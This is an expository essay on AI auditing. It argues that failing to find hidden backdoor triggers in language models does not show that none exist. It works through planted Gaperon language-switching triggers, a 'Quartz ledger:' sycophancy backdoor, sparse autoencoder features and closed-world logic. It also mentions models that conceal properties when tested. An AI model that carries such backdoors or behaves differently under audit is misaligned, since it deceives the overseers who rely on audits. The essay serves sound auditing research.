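# Does Failing to Find Hidden Triggers Show That a Model Has None?

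## Hidden triggers, model internals and audits that find nothing

An AI audit is a search for behaviour that ordinary use of a model does not reveal. The auditor may type prompts and read the answers, or may examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Many audits look for secret inputs that switch on hidden behaviours, called backdoors, or for inputs that activate a suspicious-looking component inside the model. Often the search finds nothing new, and someone has to judge how much that result shows. Governments have begun to want such searches. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, to help check adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

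In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of English-French language models in which they had planted a harmless trigger. After three particular Latin words, the model switches from English to French. Suppose a reviewer has the eight-billion-parameter version and knows the phrase, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The reviewer has also found a component inside the model, number 62731 in a catalogue of 131,072, that activates when the phrase appears. The reviewer runs 110,000 other texts through the model to see whether any of them activate the component, finds none that do, and must then record a finding.

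The reviewer is imaginary, but the numbers come from *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same comparison, made for a different purpose. It used 5,000 prompts that ended in the phrase, 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 texts from the model's training mixture. The training texts contained about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Component 62731 had a precision of 1.000, meaning that it fired only on the phrase, and a recall of 1.000, meaning that it fired on every prompt that contained the phrase. Because these figures are rounded, it could have fired elsewhere once or twice.

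### Backdoors and triggers

A trigger is an input, or a property of inputs, that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger. Somebody may have planted it, or the model may have learned it from a coincidence in its training text.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a worked example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target so that the model agrees with the user. If a user then asks for the capital of Peru and says it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. A working backdoor like this succeeds on nearly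 every triggered prompt and leaves accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged, at about 88% in Khilar's models, so the model looks normal to anyone who tests it without the phrase.

An auditor has almost no chance of finding the phrase by blind guessing. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion possible sequences of that length. Auditors can do better than guess blindly, but the number of possibilities explains why a long, competent search can still find nothing.

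The Gaperon models acquired their backdoor earlier, during the main training run, from 25,600 doctored samples. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of them, an English notice of a meeting for broadband providers. The trigger appears in the middle of a list, and the text then continues in French with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires". The two larger Gaperon models switch language on more than 98% of triggered prompts.

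### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones. These numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number.

Researchers have tried to read models neuron by neuron. This is difficult because one neuron often responds to several different kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A common explanation is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, and the label they give it is a hypothesis.

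A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its first half converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h_j$, nearly all of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the original from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a typical training objective, which adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the $h_j$. The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. The reviewer's component 62731 is one feature in an autoencoder of this family, which has 131,072 features and a target of about five active at a time.

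The features an autoencoder finds depend on the text it is trained on. Antoun and colleagues had enriched the training text so that about 1% of it contained triggers, which an auditor can do only if they already know the trigger. When they imitated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text with no triggers, the best French detector at the same layer had an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1). At a later layer, the best score was 0.17.

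Features can also fail to fire where their labels suggest they should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a known cause, in which a "math" feature may not fire on a passage of algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead. An auditor who watches only the "math" feature would conclude that the passage contains no mathematics.

### Firing a feature and changing behaviour

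An activating input is one that pushes a given neuron or feature above a stated threshold. In the Gaperon comparison the threshold was zero, so any positive value counted as firing. Unlike a trigger, an activating input need not change the model's behaviour.

Antoun and colleagues tested the link in both directions on 100 English prompts. They first left the phrase out, turned candidate features on by adding a feature's direction to the activations, and counted how often the model continued in French. Then they put the phrase back, set the candidate features to zero, and counted again. The table covers three of their autoencoders, all at the same layer. One reads the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. Another reads the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The third reads the residual stream, the running total that each layer passes to the next.

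| Where the autoencoder reads | F1 of best detector | French with features forced on, no phrase | French with phrase, features intact | French with phrase, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (includes feature 62731) | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Feed-forward | 1.000 | 1% | 99% | 98% |
| Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |

All three autoencoders have a feature that detects the phrase almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream autoencoder is useful for controlling the behaviour. Feature 62731 fires every time the phrase appears, yet no candidate feature from its autoencoder produced French in more than 1% of attempts, and the model still switched to French when the candidates were removed. So if the reviewer found another text that activates 62731, that text might not be a trigger. A new trigger might also change the model's language without activating 62731, and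 a search for texts that activate the feature would then miss it.

The expected internal signal can be missing even where the auditor has good reason to look for it. A natural way to catch a language switch is to train a classifier to identify the language from the model's activations. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tried this on the French trigger in the same model. In the middle layers, neither linear nor shallow nonlinear classifiers detected the trigger's signal, although it was passing through those layers to the output.

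*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) includes a corollary that gives a general reason for caution. If a probe gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently. Identical readings rule out such a difference only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and most probes lose a great deal of it.

### Three sentences the reviewer might write

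An empty search is an audit that ends without a trigger or activating input beyond those already known. The reviewer has one, and could report it in three ways:

- "We found none."
- "There are probably few."
- "There are none."

Sentences like these may end up in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and AI developers have since borrowed it. Developers want claims of absence because a possible backdoor leaves a gap in any such argument. Regulators want them because recent rules call for reviewable evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, as *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) observes.

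A reviewer who reports finding no hidden triggers is describing the search, and an honest report stays true even if someone finds a trigger later. How much it tells a reader about the model depends on where the reviewer looked and what would have counted as a find. *AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, scores each tool in two ways. In one test, a language model sees only the tool's output and proposes ten behaviours that the audited model might be hiding. In the other, a language model that is given the right answer judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The researchers use both tests because a tool may produce relevant evidence that is too weak for anyone to identify the behaviour. An empty search may therefore mean that nothing turned up, or that something did and nobody recognised it.

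When the reviewer says "there are probably few", that is an estimate about the model rather than a report on the search, and it depends on which inputs are counted. Triggered examples make up roughly 0.02% of Gaperon's ordinary training mixture, about 1% of the enriched mixture, and none of the filtered texts that served as controls, though the model and its triggers are the same throughout. A low rate in ordinary text also gives little protection against an attacker, who knows the phrase and can type it at will. With a well-chosen sample, though, the estimate can be defensible, and simple arithmetic gives the rate that a sample of a given size can rule out.

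The claim "there are none" covers every input in a set, called its domain, so one counterexample refutes it. Gaperon has a second trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", which switches the model from English to German. Feature 62731 fires on that phrase too, again with precision and recall of 1.000. The control texts could not have revealed this, because Antoun and colleagues had removed every training text that contained a trigger, which was sensible for their purposes. A reviewer who concluded from 110,000 clean texts that nothing else fires this feature would have been wrong.

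A larger search might well have found the German phrase, but it could not have proved that no others exist. A logic text from UT Austin makes the same point about albino peacocks. Someone could look around for a long time without seeing one, but that would not prove that there are none, and in fact they do exist. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and no finite number of failed attempts can cover them all. Capping the length makes the number finite but still too large to search exhaustively. With the vocabulary of Khilar's model, the number of different 1,024-token prompts has more than 4,800 digits.

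Seth and Sankarapu argue that no amount of behavioural testing can distinguish a model that conceals a property whenever it is tested from one that never had the property, because both produce the same test results. They therefore consider behavioural tests sufficient evidence that a capability is present, but insufficient evidence that a hidden objective is absent. Their argument concerns models that behave differently under test, which is a stronger assumption than anything in the Gaperon case. An ordinary backdoor can stay hidden simply because the tester doesn't know the trigger phrase.

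### The timetable and the address book

People routinely infer that something doesn't exist because it isn't on a list, and they are often right. The inference works for an airline's timetable, which lists every flight the airline runs, but not for an address book, which doesn't list everyone who exists.

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) distinguishes two ways to treat what a database leaves out. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is not known or derivable counts as false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, whatever one can neither derive nor refute counts as unknown. Reiter acknowledges that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain.

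An address book does not meet that condition. In *A Comparison of Two Modelling Paradigms in the Semantic Web*, Patel-Schneider and Horrocks give a similar example, a personal web page that lists the people its owner knows. If John Smith's page lists Bill Jones and William Jones, nobody should infer that he knows only two people. They allow the closed reading for a database of flight reservations, where one can reasonably assume that every reservation is on file.

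Whether something missing from a list can be taken as false depends on how the list was made. An airline writes its timetable and then flies it, so a flight that isn't listed doesn't run. The owner of an address book adds people as they turn up, so someone who isn't listed may still have an address. The reviewer built the list of inputs that fire feature 62731 in this second way, and it has one entry. Under a closed-world reading, the German phrase doesn't fire the feature because it isn't listed, which is false. Under an open-world reading, whether it fires the feature is unknown, and the reviewer did not in fact know.

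Gaperon's makers have an advantage with the triggers they planted. They chose the phrases and put them into the training data themselves, so they know which inputs should activate those triggers. For feature 62731, or a backdoor that the model picked up by accident, they are in the same position as everyone else: they can know where to look inside the model without knowing which inputs will activate it.

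## When logic lets "not found" mean "there is none"

A reviewer in that position has a short list of inputs that activate the feature and must decide what to say about all the others. Reiter stated the closed-world reading of such a list as an exact rule. Applying that rule to an audit shows what the reviewer would have to assume and where the assumption fails.

### The closed-world rule on a small audit

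The rule works on a knowledge base, which is a set of recorded statements together with whatever follows from them. The simplest statements are ground atoms. A ground atom applies a predicate to something that has a name, as in Activates(nocturnus), which states that the input named "nocturnus" activates feature 62731. Reiter's rule takes every ground atom that the base does not entail and adds its negation:

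$$\mathrm{CWA}(KB) = KB \cup \{\neg A : A \text{ is a ground atom and } KB \nvdash A\}$$

Here $KB \nvdash A$ means that $A$ does not follow from the base.

Suppose the reviewer's base names four inputs. "Nocturnus" is a prompt with the phrase that switches the model to French, and "illustrium" is a prompt with the phrase that switches it to German. "Request" is an ordinary translation request, and "article" is an ordinary training text. The reviewer has tested all of them except illustrium and has recorded one fact, Activates(nocturnus).

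Suppose we ask which of the four inputs leave the feature inactive. The base does not entail that illustrium, request or article activates it, so the rule adds three negations, and the closed-world answer lists all three inputs. The open-world answer is an empty list, because it has to follow from what the base already contains, and nothing there proves that any input leaves the feature inactive. The closed-world answer is wrong about illustrium, while the open-world answer contains no errors but omits two things the reviewer knows.

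Reiter's example has four teachers, three students, and a table that lists four pairs of teachers and the students they teach. The query "Which teachers do not teach student B?" again has an empty open-world answer, which Reiter calls counterintuitive. Without the closed-world rule, the database would also have to store the eight negative facts to give the expected answer. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so leaving them implicit is convenient.

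Large databases show both why the closed-world assumption is convenient and why it is risky. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) describes Freebase, a public collection of 637 million facts about 40 million things. More than 10<sup>19</sup> facts of that form were possible, too many for anyone to list the false ones. But Freebase also lacked a birthplace for 71% of the people in it, and a closed-world reading would wrongly conclude that those people had no birthplace.

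The reviewer can get more than an empty list without assuming a closed world. They ran the request and the article and saw the feature stay at zero, so they can record both results as negative facts. The open-world answer then becomes "request and article", with illustrium still unknown, which is what the tests support.

Reiter proved that for a large class of bases, including this one, recording negative facts does not change the answers the closed-world rule gives. The rule therefore gives the same answer about illustrium whether the reviewer ran 110,000 clean texts or none. This is a serious defect in an audit, where nearly all the work goes into tests that come back negative.

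### When the rule contradicts the evidence

The rule can also turn a consistent base into an inconsistent one. Suppose an analysis of a model's weights establishes that one of two phrases, A or B, is a trigger, but not which. The base contains one statement:

$$\mathrm{Trigger}(A) \lor \mathrm{Trigger}(B)$$

Trigger(A) does not follow from it, because B might be the trigger, so the rule adds ¬Trigger(A). By the same reasoning, it adds ¬Trigger(B). The base now implies both that at least one of the phrases is a trigger and that neither is. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it also implies that every prompt is a trigger.

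Under the open-world assumption, the same evidence causes no trouble. Reiter allows an "indefinite" answer, "A or B", when the base doesn't establish which is true. He proved that closed-world answers never take this form. The closed-world assumption allows no gaps in the information in the base, and "A or B" leaves open which one is true.

The problem does not arise in Horn bases, which contain only Horn clauses. A Horn clause has at most one positive part. "If a prompt contains the Latin phrase, it activates the feature" and "this article does not activate the feature" are both Horn clauses. "A or B is a trigger" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive parts.

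If the base is Horn and consistent, it fits a minimal state of affairs in which the only true atoms are those true in every state that fits the base. This works because each rule has a single conclusion. When a rule's conditions hold in every state that fits the base, its conclusion does too, so the conclusion is also true in the minimal state. The closed-world rule denies exactly the atoms that are false in the minimal state, so its additions are all true there and cannot contradict the base.

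Three states fit the base "A or B": only A is a trigger, only B is, or both are. No atom is true in all three, so the stripped-down state has no triggers, which contradicts the evidence that at least one of A and B is a trigger.

The reviewer could make the base Horn again by leaving out the finding about A and B. The rule could then be used, without contradiction, to deny that either phrase is a trigger. At least one of those denials would still be false, so consistency is only weak evidence that an audit record is correct.

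John McCarthy's circumscription, published in 1980, avoids the contradiction in a different way. It compares the states that fit the base and keeps those in which a chosen predicate covers as little as possible. If $T(P)$ is everything the base states about a predicate $P$, circumscribing $P$ gives

$$T(P) \land \neg \exists p\,[\,T(p) \land p < P\,]$$

where $p < P$ means that $p$ covers some of the things that $P$ covers and nothing else. In the example, "A alone" and "B alone" survive, and "both" drops out because it contains more triggers than it needs to. The conclusion is that exactly one of the phrases is a trigger.

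That is consistent, but the evidence didn't rule out both. Reiter later made this objection with a coin tossed onto a chessboard. The coin may land on a black square, on a white one, or across the line between them, and circumscription wrongly excludes the last case. For a model like Gaperon, which has two working triggers, a preference for the smallest number of triggers would mislead an auditor.

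McCarthy was thinking of puzzles such as the one in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver should not propose walking to a bridge, even though the puzzle doesn't rule one out. The solver can infer that there is no bridge because people who set puzzles mention everything that matters, but an auditor has no similar assurance about what a neural network contains.

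### A search has to finish before it can fail

Reiter's rule depends on what does not follow from the base, and a computer cannot always find that out. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, proposed that programs that answer questions by searching for proofs may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, explain that the failure must be finite, meaning that the search forms a finite tree of attempted proofs and every branch ends in failure.

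An audit closely resembles this kind of search. For the question "Does anything other than nocturnus activate the feature?", the tree has a branch for every other input. Running the model on an input closes its branch, which succeeds if the feature fires and fails otherwise. The reviewer can close every branch for the 110,000 control texts. But if the question covers every prompt of up to 1,024 tokens, almost every branch is still open when the budget runs out. Clark's rule then permits no conclusion, because the search has stopped without failing.

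Some searches never finish. Apt and Bol's smallest example is a program with one rule, "p if p". To prove p, the computer must first prove p, and so on forever, so the query neither succeeds nor finitely fails. Melvin Fitting gives such queries a third truth value, halfway between false and true. The result of an audit that stops when the money runs out also belongs somewhere between yes and no, even though the audit does end.

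A branch also stays open if the test on it was inconclusive. Reading a feature's value settles whether an input activated the feature. Watching for a change of language is less decisive. Even the larger Gaperon models fail to switch languages on a small share of triggered prompts, so one English continuation does not prove that a prompt contains no trigger.

Clark restricted the rule to negative statements about named things. Suppose a base contains Trigger(nocturnus) and the rule "an input is clean if it is not a trigger". A program that ignores the restriction can give the wrong answer when asked whether any input is clean. It searches for a trigger, finds nocturnus, and answers that nothing is clean. When asked about the translation request by name, the same program fails to prove that the request is a trigger and answers that it is clean. Apt and Bol give a version of this example with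 zero and the positive numbers, and note that most systems for the programming language Prolog would give both answers.

Clark also worked out what a program takes for granted when it uses the rule. A recorded fact gives a sufficient condition: if an input is nocturnus, it activates the feature. Clark's completion of the base makes the condition necessary as well:

$$\mathrm{Activates}(x) \leftrightarrow x = \text{nocturnus}$$

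If the reviewer later records that illustrium activates the feature, the right-hand side becomes "x = nocturnus or x = illustrium". The completion also includes axioms under which different names stand for different things. If the base has no entries for a predicate, the completion makes that predicate false of everything. So if an auditor has found no triggers, completing the record adds the statement that there are none.

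Clark showed that every negative conclusion the rule reaches follows from the completed base. Jaffar (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs. If the completed base entails that a named thing lacks a property, the rule can reach that conclusion by finite failure. The inference from "not found" to "false" is therefore exactly as strong as the "only if" that the completion adds. Searching the whole record does not test that "only if", so the auditor needs separate evidence that the record has no missing entries.

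### Inputs that have no name in the base

Even a correct set of negations about named inputs does not add up to "no input". The reviewer's base may establish that request and article leave the feature inactive, and a later test might do the same for some other prompt, but an input that the base never names could still activate it. To rule that out, the base needs a domain closure axiom, which lists everything there is:

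$$\forall x\,(x = \text{nocturnus} \lor x = \text{illustrium} \lor x = \text{request} \lor x = \text{article})$$

This axiom lets us prove a universal claim by checking each case. Without it, the base does not rule out a fifth input that activates the feature.

Domain closure is a factual claim that can be false. Apt and Bol describe an odd result of getting it wrong by accident. If a program contains the single fact p(a) and "a" is the only name in the language, then everything in the program's smallest model has the property p. Similarly, if an audit record named only the input nocturnus, every input in its smallest model would activate the feature. One way to avoid this is to use a language with unlimited names, so that things the program doesn't mention still count.

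Domain closure can also clash with what an auditor knows. Suppose the auditor learns from a reliable informant that someone planted a trigger, but not which phrase it is. The base then contains "some input is a trigger" without naming one. The closed-world rule adds a denial for each named input. The base is still consistent, because the trigger may be an unnamed input. Adding domain closure makes it contradictory. The contradiction is useful because it shows that at least one denial is false or the list of inputs is incomplete.

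Domain closure is easy for the 110,000 control texts because the file lists them all. Nobody could write out such a list for every prompt of up to 1,024 tokens, and for prompts of unlimited length the axiom can't be written in this form even in principle.

### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

In ordinary deduction, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but it can remove one drawn from the closed-world rule. Moore (1983), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, gives the standard example of such non-monotonic reasoning. People who know that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly. When they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the assumption, although everything they knew before is still true.

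The same thing happens with the reviewer's base. Under the closed-world rule, a base containing only Activates(nocturnus) implies that illustrium does not activate the feature. If somebody then runs the German phrase, sees the feature fire and records it, that conclusion no longer follows, although nobody has removed a fact from the base. A reviewer who had reported illustrium as unknown would have nothing to retract.

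Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of this reasoning. The static use applies when the available information is complete and omits negative facts only to save space, as in an airline's timetable. The dynamic use applies when the information is incomplete and people jump to a conclusion they may later have to give up. Only the static use directly justifies the closed-world assumption.

"Nothing else activates feature 62731" reads as if it came from a complete list, like a timetable. If the reviewer wrote it after testing only a sample, the claim goes beyond the evidence, and a reader of the report can't tell this from the sentence alone. If a later test refutes the claim, every argument that used it as a premise loses that support, including any in a safety case.

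### Closing only part of the world

An auditor can treat part of a domain as closed and leave the rest open. In the 1990s Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld worked on software agents that had to plan with incomplete information about a computer system. An agent that has just listed all the files in a directory can conclude that a file missing from the list is not in that directory, but it can't conclude anything about other directories. They called this kind of knowledge local closed-world information. The agent records which parts of the system are closed and treats the rest as open.

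Nickel and colleagues mention a looser rule, the local closed-world assumption, that researchers often use when they train machine learning models on databases such as Freebase. If the database lists at least one birthplace for a person, any other birthplace is treated as false. This is a reasonable guess for birthplaces, since people have only one, but it would be a bad guess for features. The reviewer's record lists one activating phrase for feature 62731, so under this rule the German phrase would be treated as one that doesn't activate it.

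Database researchers made the closed parts explicit. Amihai Motro argued in 1989 that a database has integrity when it is both valid, meaning it contains only true facts, and complete, meaning it contains all the true facts of the kind it covers. A completeness statement is a claim that a specific part of the data is complete. In 1996 Alon Levy studied when an incomplete database can still give a complete answer. For example, a list of the items that appear on both of two lists is complete if both lists are, but may have gaps if either of them might.

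The reviewer could write a completeness statement like this:

> For this version of the model and this autoencoder, with a threshold of zero, the record lists every text in file S that activates feature 62731. File S contains the 110,000 control texts.

In logical notation, it states

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{InS}(x) \land \mathrm{Activates}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Listed}(x))$$

The statement implies that any text in S that activates the feature is on the record. A control text that is in S but not on the record therefore does not activate the feature. This follows by ordinary deduction, without a closed-world rule. The statement does not apply to the German phrase, which is not in S, so the phrase's absence from the record does not show whether it activates the feature.

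| Input | In S? | On the record? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control text | Yes | No | It does not activate the feature |
| A prompt with the French-switching phrase | No | Yes | It activates the feature, because the record is valid |
| A prompt with the German-switching phrase | No | No | Unknown |
| Two control texts joined together | No | No | Unknown |

A statement about every text in a file doesn't cover variations on those texts, such as two of them joined together. A language model computes its activations for a word partly from the words before it, so a feature that doesn't fire on either text alone might fire when one follows the other. But if another team makes the same statement about a second file, for the same model, autoencoder and threshold, the two statements together cover every text in either file.

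Levy's result about combined lists matters when the reviewer wants to connect the feature with behaviour. Suppose the reviewer read the feature's value on every text in S but did not let the model write continuations. The reviewer then has a complete list of the texts in S that activate the feature, but not of those that switch the language. Because the first list is empty, the reviewer can conclude that no text in S does both. But the reviewer can't conclude that no text in S switches the language, since a trigger might do so without activating feature 62731.

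A completeness statement is a premise that needs its own evidence. The published figures would not be enough to support this one, because they are rounded and a single unlisted activation in S would make it false. To check it, the reviewer needs the logged value for each text.

Simon Razniewski and colleagues have since surveyed this work in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*. They review ways to state which parts of a large collection of facts are complete, when the whole can't be called complete, and to estimate how much of the rest is missing. They use recall for the share of the true facts that a collection contains. If recall can be measured, an auditor can report an estimate instead of having to choose between "complete" and "unknown". For triggers, auditors usually measure it by planting some and counting how many the search finds.

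### The elder brother

People often conclude that something doesn't exist without searching for it or consulting a complete list. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, gives a standard example. He has no direct evidence that he lacks an older brother, but he believes he would know if he had one. Since he doesn't know of any, he concludes that he has none.

Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, developed a logic for an ideally rational person who reasons about their own beliefs, and called it autoepistemic logic. In that logic the argument about the brother is short. Let $B$ stand for "I have an elder brother" and $KB$ for "I know that I have an elder brother" (here $K$ means "I know that", and $KB$ is not the knowledge base):

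$$B \rightarrow KB, \quad \neg KB \quad \therefore \quad \neg B$$

The argument is valid. In conversation, people usually say only that they know of no brother and leave out the claim that they would know if they had one. The conclusion depends on that unspoken premise, which is plausible because brothers normally grow up in the same family and parents talk about their children. It can still be false, for instance if the parents gave a first son up for adoption and never mentioned him.

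An auditor who moves from "we found no trigger" to "there is no trigger" needs the premise that this search would have found a trigger if the model had one. The reviewer of feature 62731 would likewise need the premise that any other phrase that activates the feature would have appeared in the control texts. That premise is false because the filtered control texts could not have contained the German phrase.

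This form of argument makes failures easier to diagnose. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński explain Moore's distinction between two ways of being wrong. Someone who reasons from "most birds fly" to "this bird flies" can reach a false conclusion from true premises, whereas someone who reasons from "I would know" can do so only if a premise is false. If an audit argues in this second way, its search really does find nothing, and a trigger later turns up, the auditor knows that the mistake was in the claim about what the search would have found.

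People can also agree on what an absence means. Denecker and colleagues describe an airport customs database that records nationality only for passengers who are not American. By the database keepers' convention, a blank entry means "American". Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, count the closed-world assumption among conventions of this kind, which take the form "unless I tell you otherwise". They put the elder brother example in a different category, things that one would know if they were so. In another category, a whole group of people is confident because every known case fits, as with the belief that no fast method exists for certain hard computing problems.

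A convention can settle what a blank in a record means only if the people who fill in the record already know the answer. An audit record can look like the customs database, but its blanks don't establish that there is no trigger, because the reviewer doesn't know before testing which phrases activate the feature. Shared confidence among reviewers doesn't replace that knowledge. If several teams search a model with the same kind of prompts and find nothing, they may all have missed the same phrase.

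The premise also needs support from outside the argument. In Moore's logic, a person whose only premise is "if I believe P, then P is true" can consistently believe P. Believing P lets them derive P from the premise, and P then justifies the belief. Denecker and colleagues regard such self-supporting beliefs as a defect if the logic is meant to capture what a theory can prove. An audit can be similarly circular if the auditor trusts the search because it found no trigger in a model that seems clean, and believes the model is clean because a trustworthy search found no trigger.

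### Grounds for closing the domain

Failing to find a trigger can justify concluding that there is none if the search was exhaustive, if a proof rules triggers out, or if there is an independent reason to think that a trigger would have been noticed.

An exhaustive search needs a finite domain, a list of everything in it, and a test that gives a definite result for each item. The reviewer meets those conditions for activations in the control file. An auditor could also meet them for much more interesting domains that are small enough. For example, Khilar's model has only 49,152 possible one-token prompts, so running all of them would be easy. The conclusion would cover only those prompts, and not longer ones such as the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:".

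A proof can cover a domain that nobody could search. Suppose a mathematical analysis of the weights shows that a feature's value stays below its activation threshold for every prompt of a given form. Then "No prompt of this form activates the feature" follows from the knowledge base, and it holds under both the open-world and closed-world assumptions. Later test results can't overturn it unless they reveal a mistake in the proof or its premises, such as a difference between the model analyzed and the one people actually run.

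Without either, the auditor has to argue as Reichgelt does about his brother. Gaperon's makers can do this for triggers planted on purpose, but not for any that the model picked up by accident. An outside auditor can support such an argument by measuring how often the same search finds triggers that researchers have planted. A high detection rate makes it more likely, though rarely certain, that the search would have found a similar trigger. It is much weaker evidence about kinds of triggers that nobody planted.

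## Stating a claim about what a neuron or feature responds to

Auditors need to know exactly what they are searching for before they can measure how often a search succeeds. Claims about a model's internals are often short labels, such as "this neuron detects buildings" or "this feature detects the French trigger", which leave much unspecified about what the neuron or feature responds to.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire only when one particular visual feature was present, such as the colour red. Anyone who takes "this neuron detects buildings" to describe a neuron like that is accepting two claims:

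$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Building}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Fires}(x)), \qquad \forall x\,(\mathrm{Fires}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Building}(x))$$

The claim is that every picture of a building makes the neuron fire and no other picture does. Running pictures of buildings through the model tests only the first part. The second part is a claim of absence, like "there are no other triggers", and it needs its own evidence. It has the same form as the "only if" that Clark's completion adds to a record of known facts.

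### Recall, precision and what a claim must fix

Real neurons rarely satisfy either claim without exception, so researchers report rates. Recall is the share of building pictures that make the neuron fire. Precision is the share of the pictures that make it fire that really show a building:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{building}), \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{building} \mid \text{fires})$$

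Many studies measure the false-positive rate instead of precision. The false-positive rate is the share of pictures without a building that make the neuron fire. If it is zero on a set of pictures, precision on that set is perfect. Otherwise, precision can be low even when the false-positive rate is low, because precision also depends on how common buildings are.

For someone else to be able to check a claim about a neuron or feature, it has to fix four things:

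- The component, meaning which neuron of which model, or which feature of which autoencoder. A feature number is meaningless without the file it comes from. As *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can produce different concepts.
- The threshold above which the component counts as firing.
- The domain that the words "nothing else" cover.
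- The exceptions, meaning any inputs already known to break the rule.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the three Latin words that switch the model to French also work in other orders. The planted order, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", works 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders work about 96% of the time, and the complete reversal works about 70% of the time. A record that lists only the planted order as the French trigger therefore omits at least five other phrases. Feature 62731's perfect score on the planted order doesn't show whether it also fires on the rearranged phrases.

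### Concept induction

Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and their colleagues at Kansas State University have tested neuron labels like "building" with tools from knowledge representation. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. It classified about 86% of the validation images correctly. They then tried to label the 64 neurons in a layer near its output.

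The classifier processed 1,370 images from ADE20K, a public collection in which people have listed the objects in each scene. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that produced at least 80% of its highest recorded activation, and the negative examples were images that produced at most 20%. In a step called concept induction, a reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of about two million concepts, derived from Wikipedia, for one that fitted the positive examples and not the negative ones. For neuron 1, the program returned "crosswalk".

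The researchers treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new pictures. A Google image search for "cross walk" gave them 233, of which they used 186 at this stage. Neuron 1 fired on 165 of those, or 88.7%. It also fired on 28.9% of the pictures they had found by searching for the other neurons' labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures made the neuron fire, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". Here are some of the results:

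| Proposed label | Coverage on the original images | Fires on pictures of the label | Fires on other pictures | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% | Yes |
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | Yes |
| Skyscraper (neuron 22) | 0.992 | 99.4% | 54.9% | Yes |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% | Yes |
| Central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | Yes |
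| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% | No |
| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% | No |

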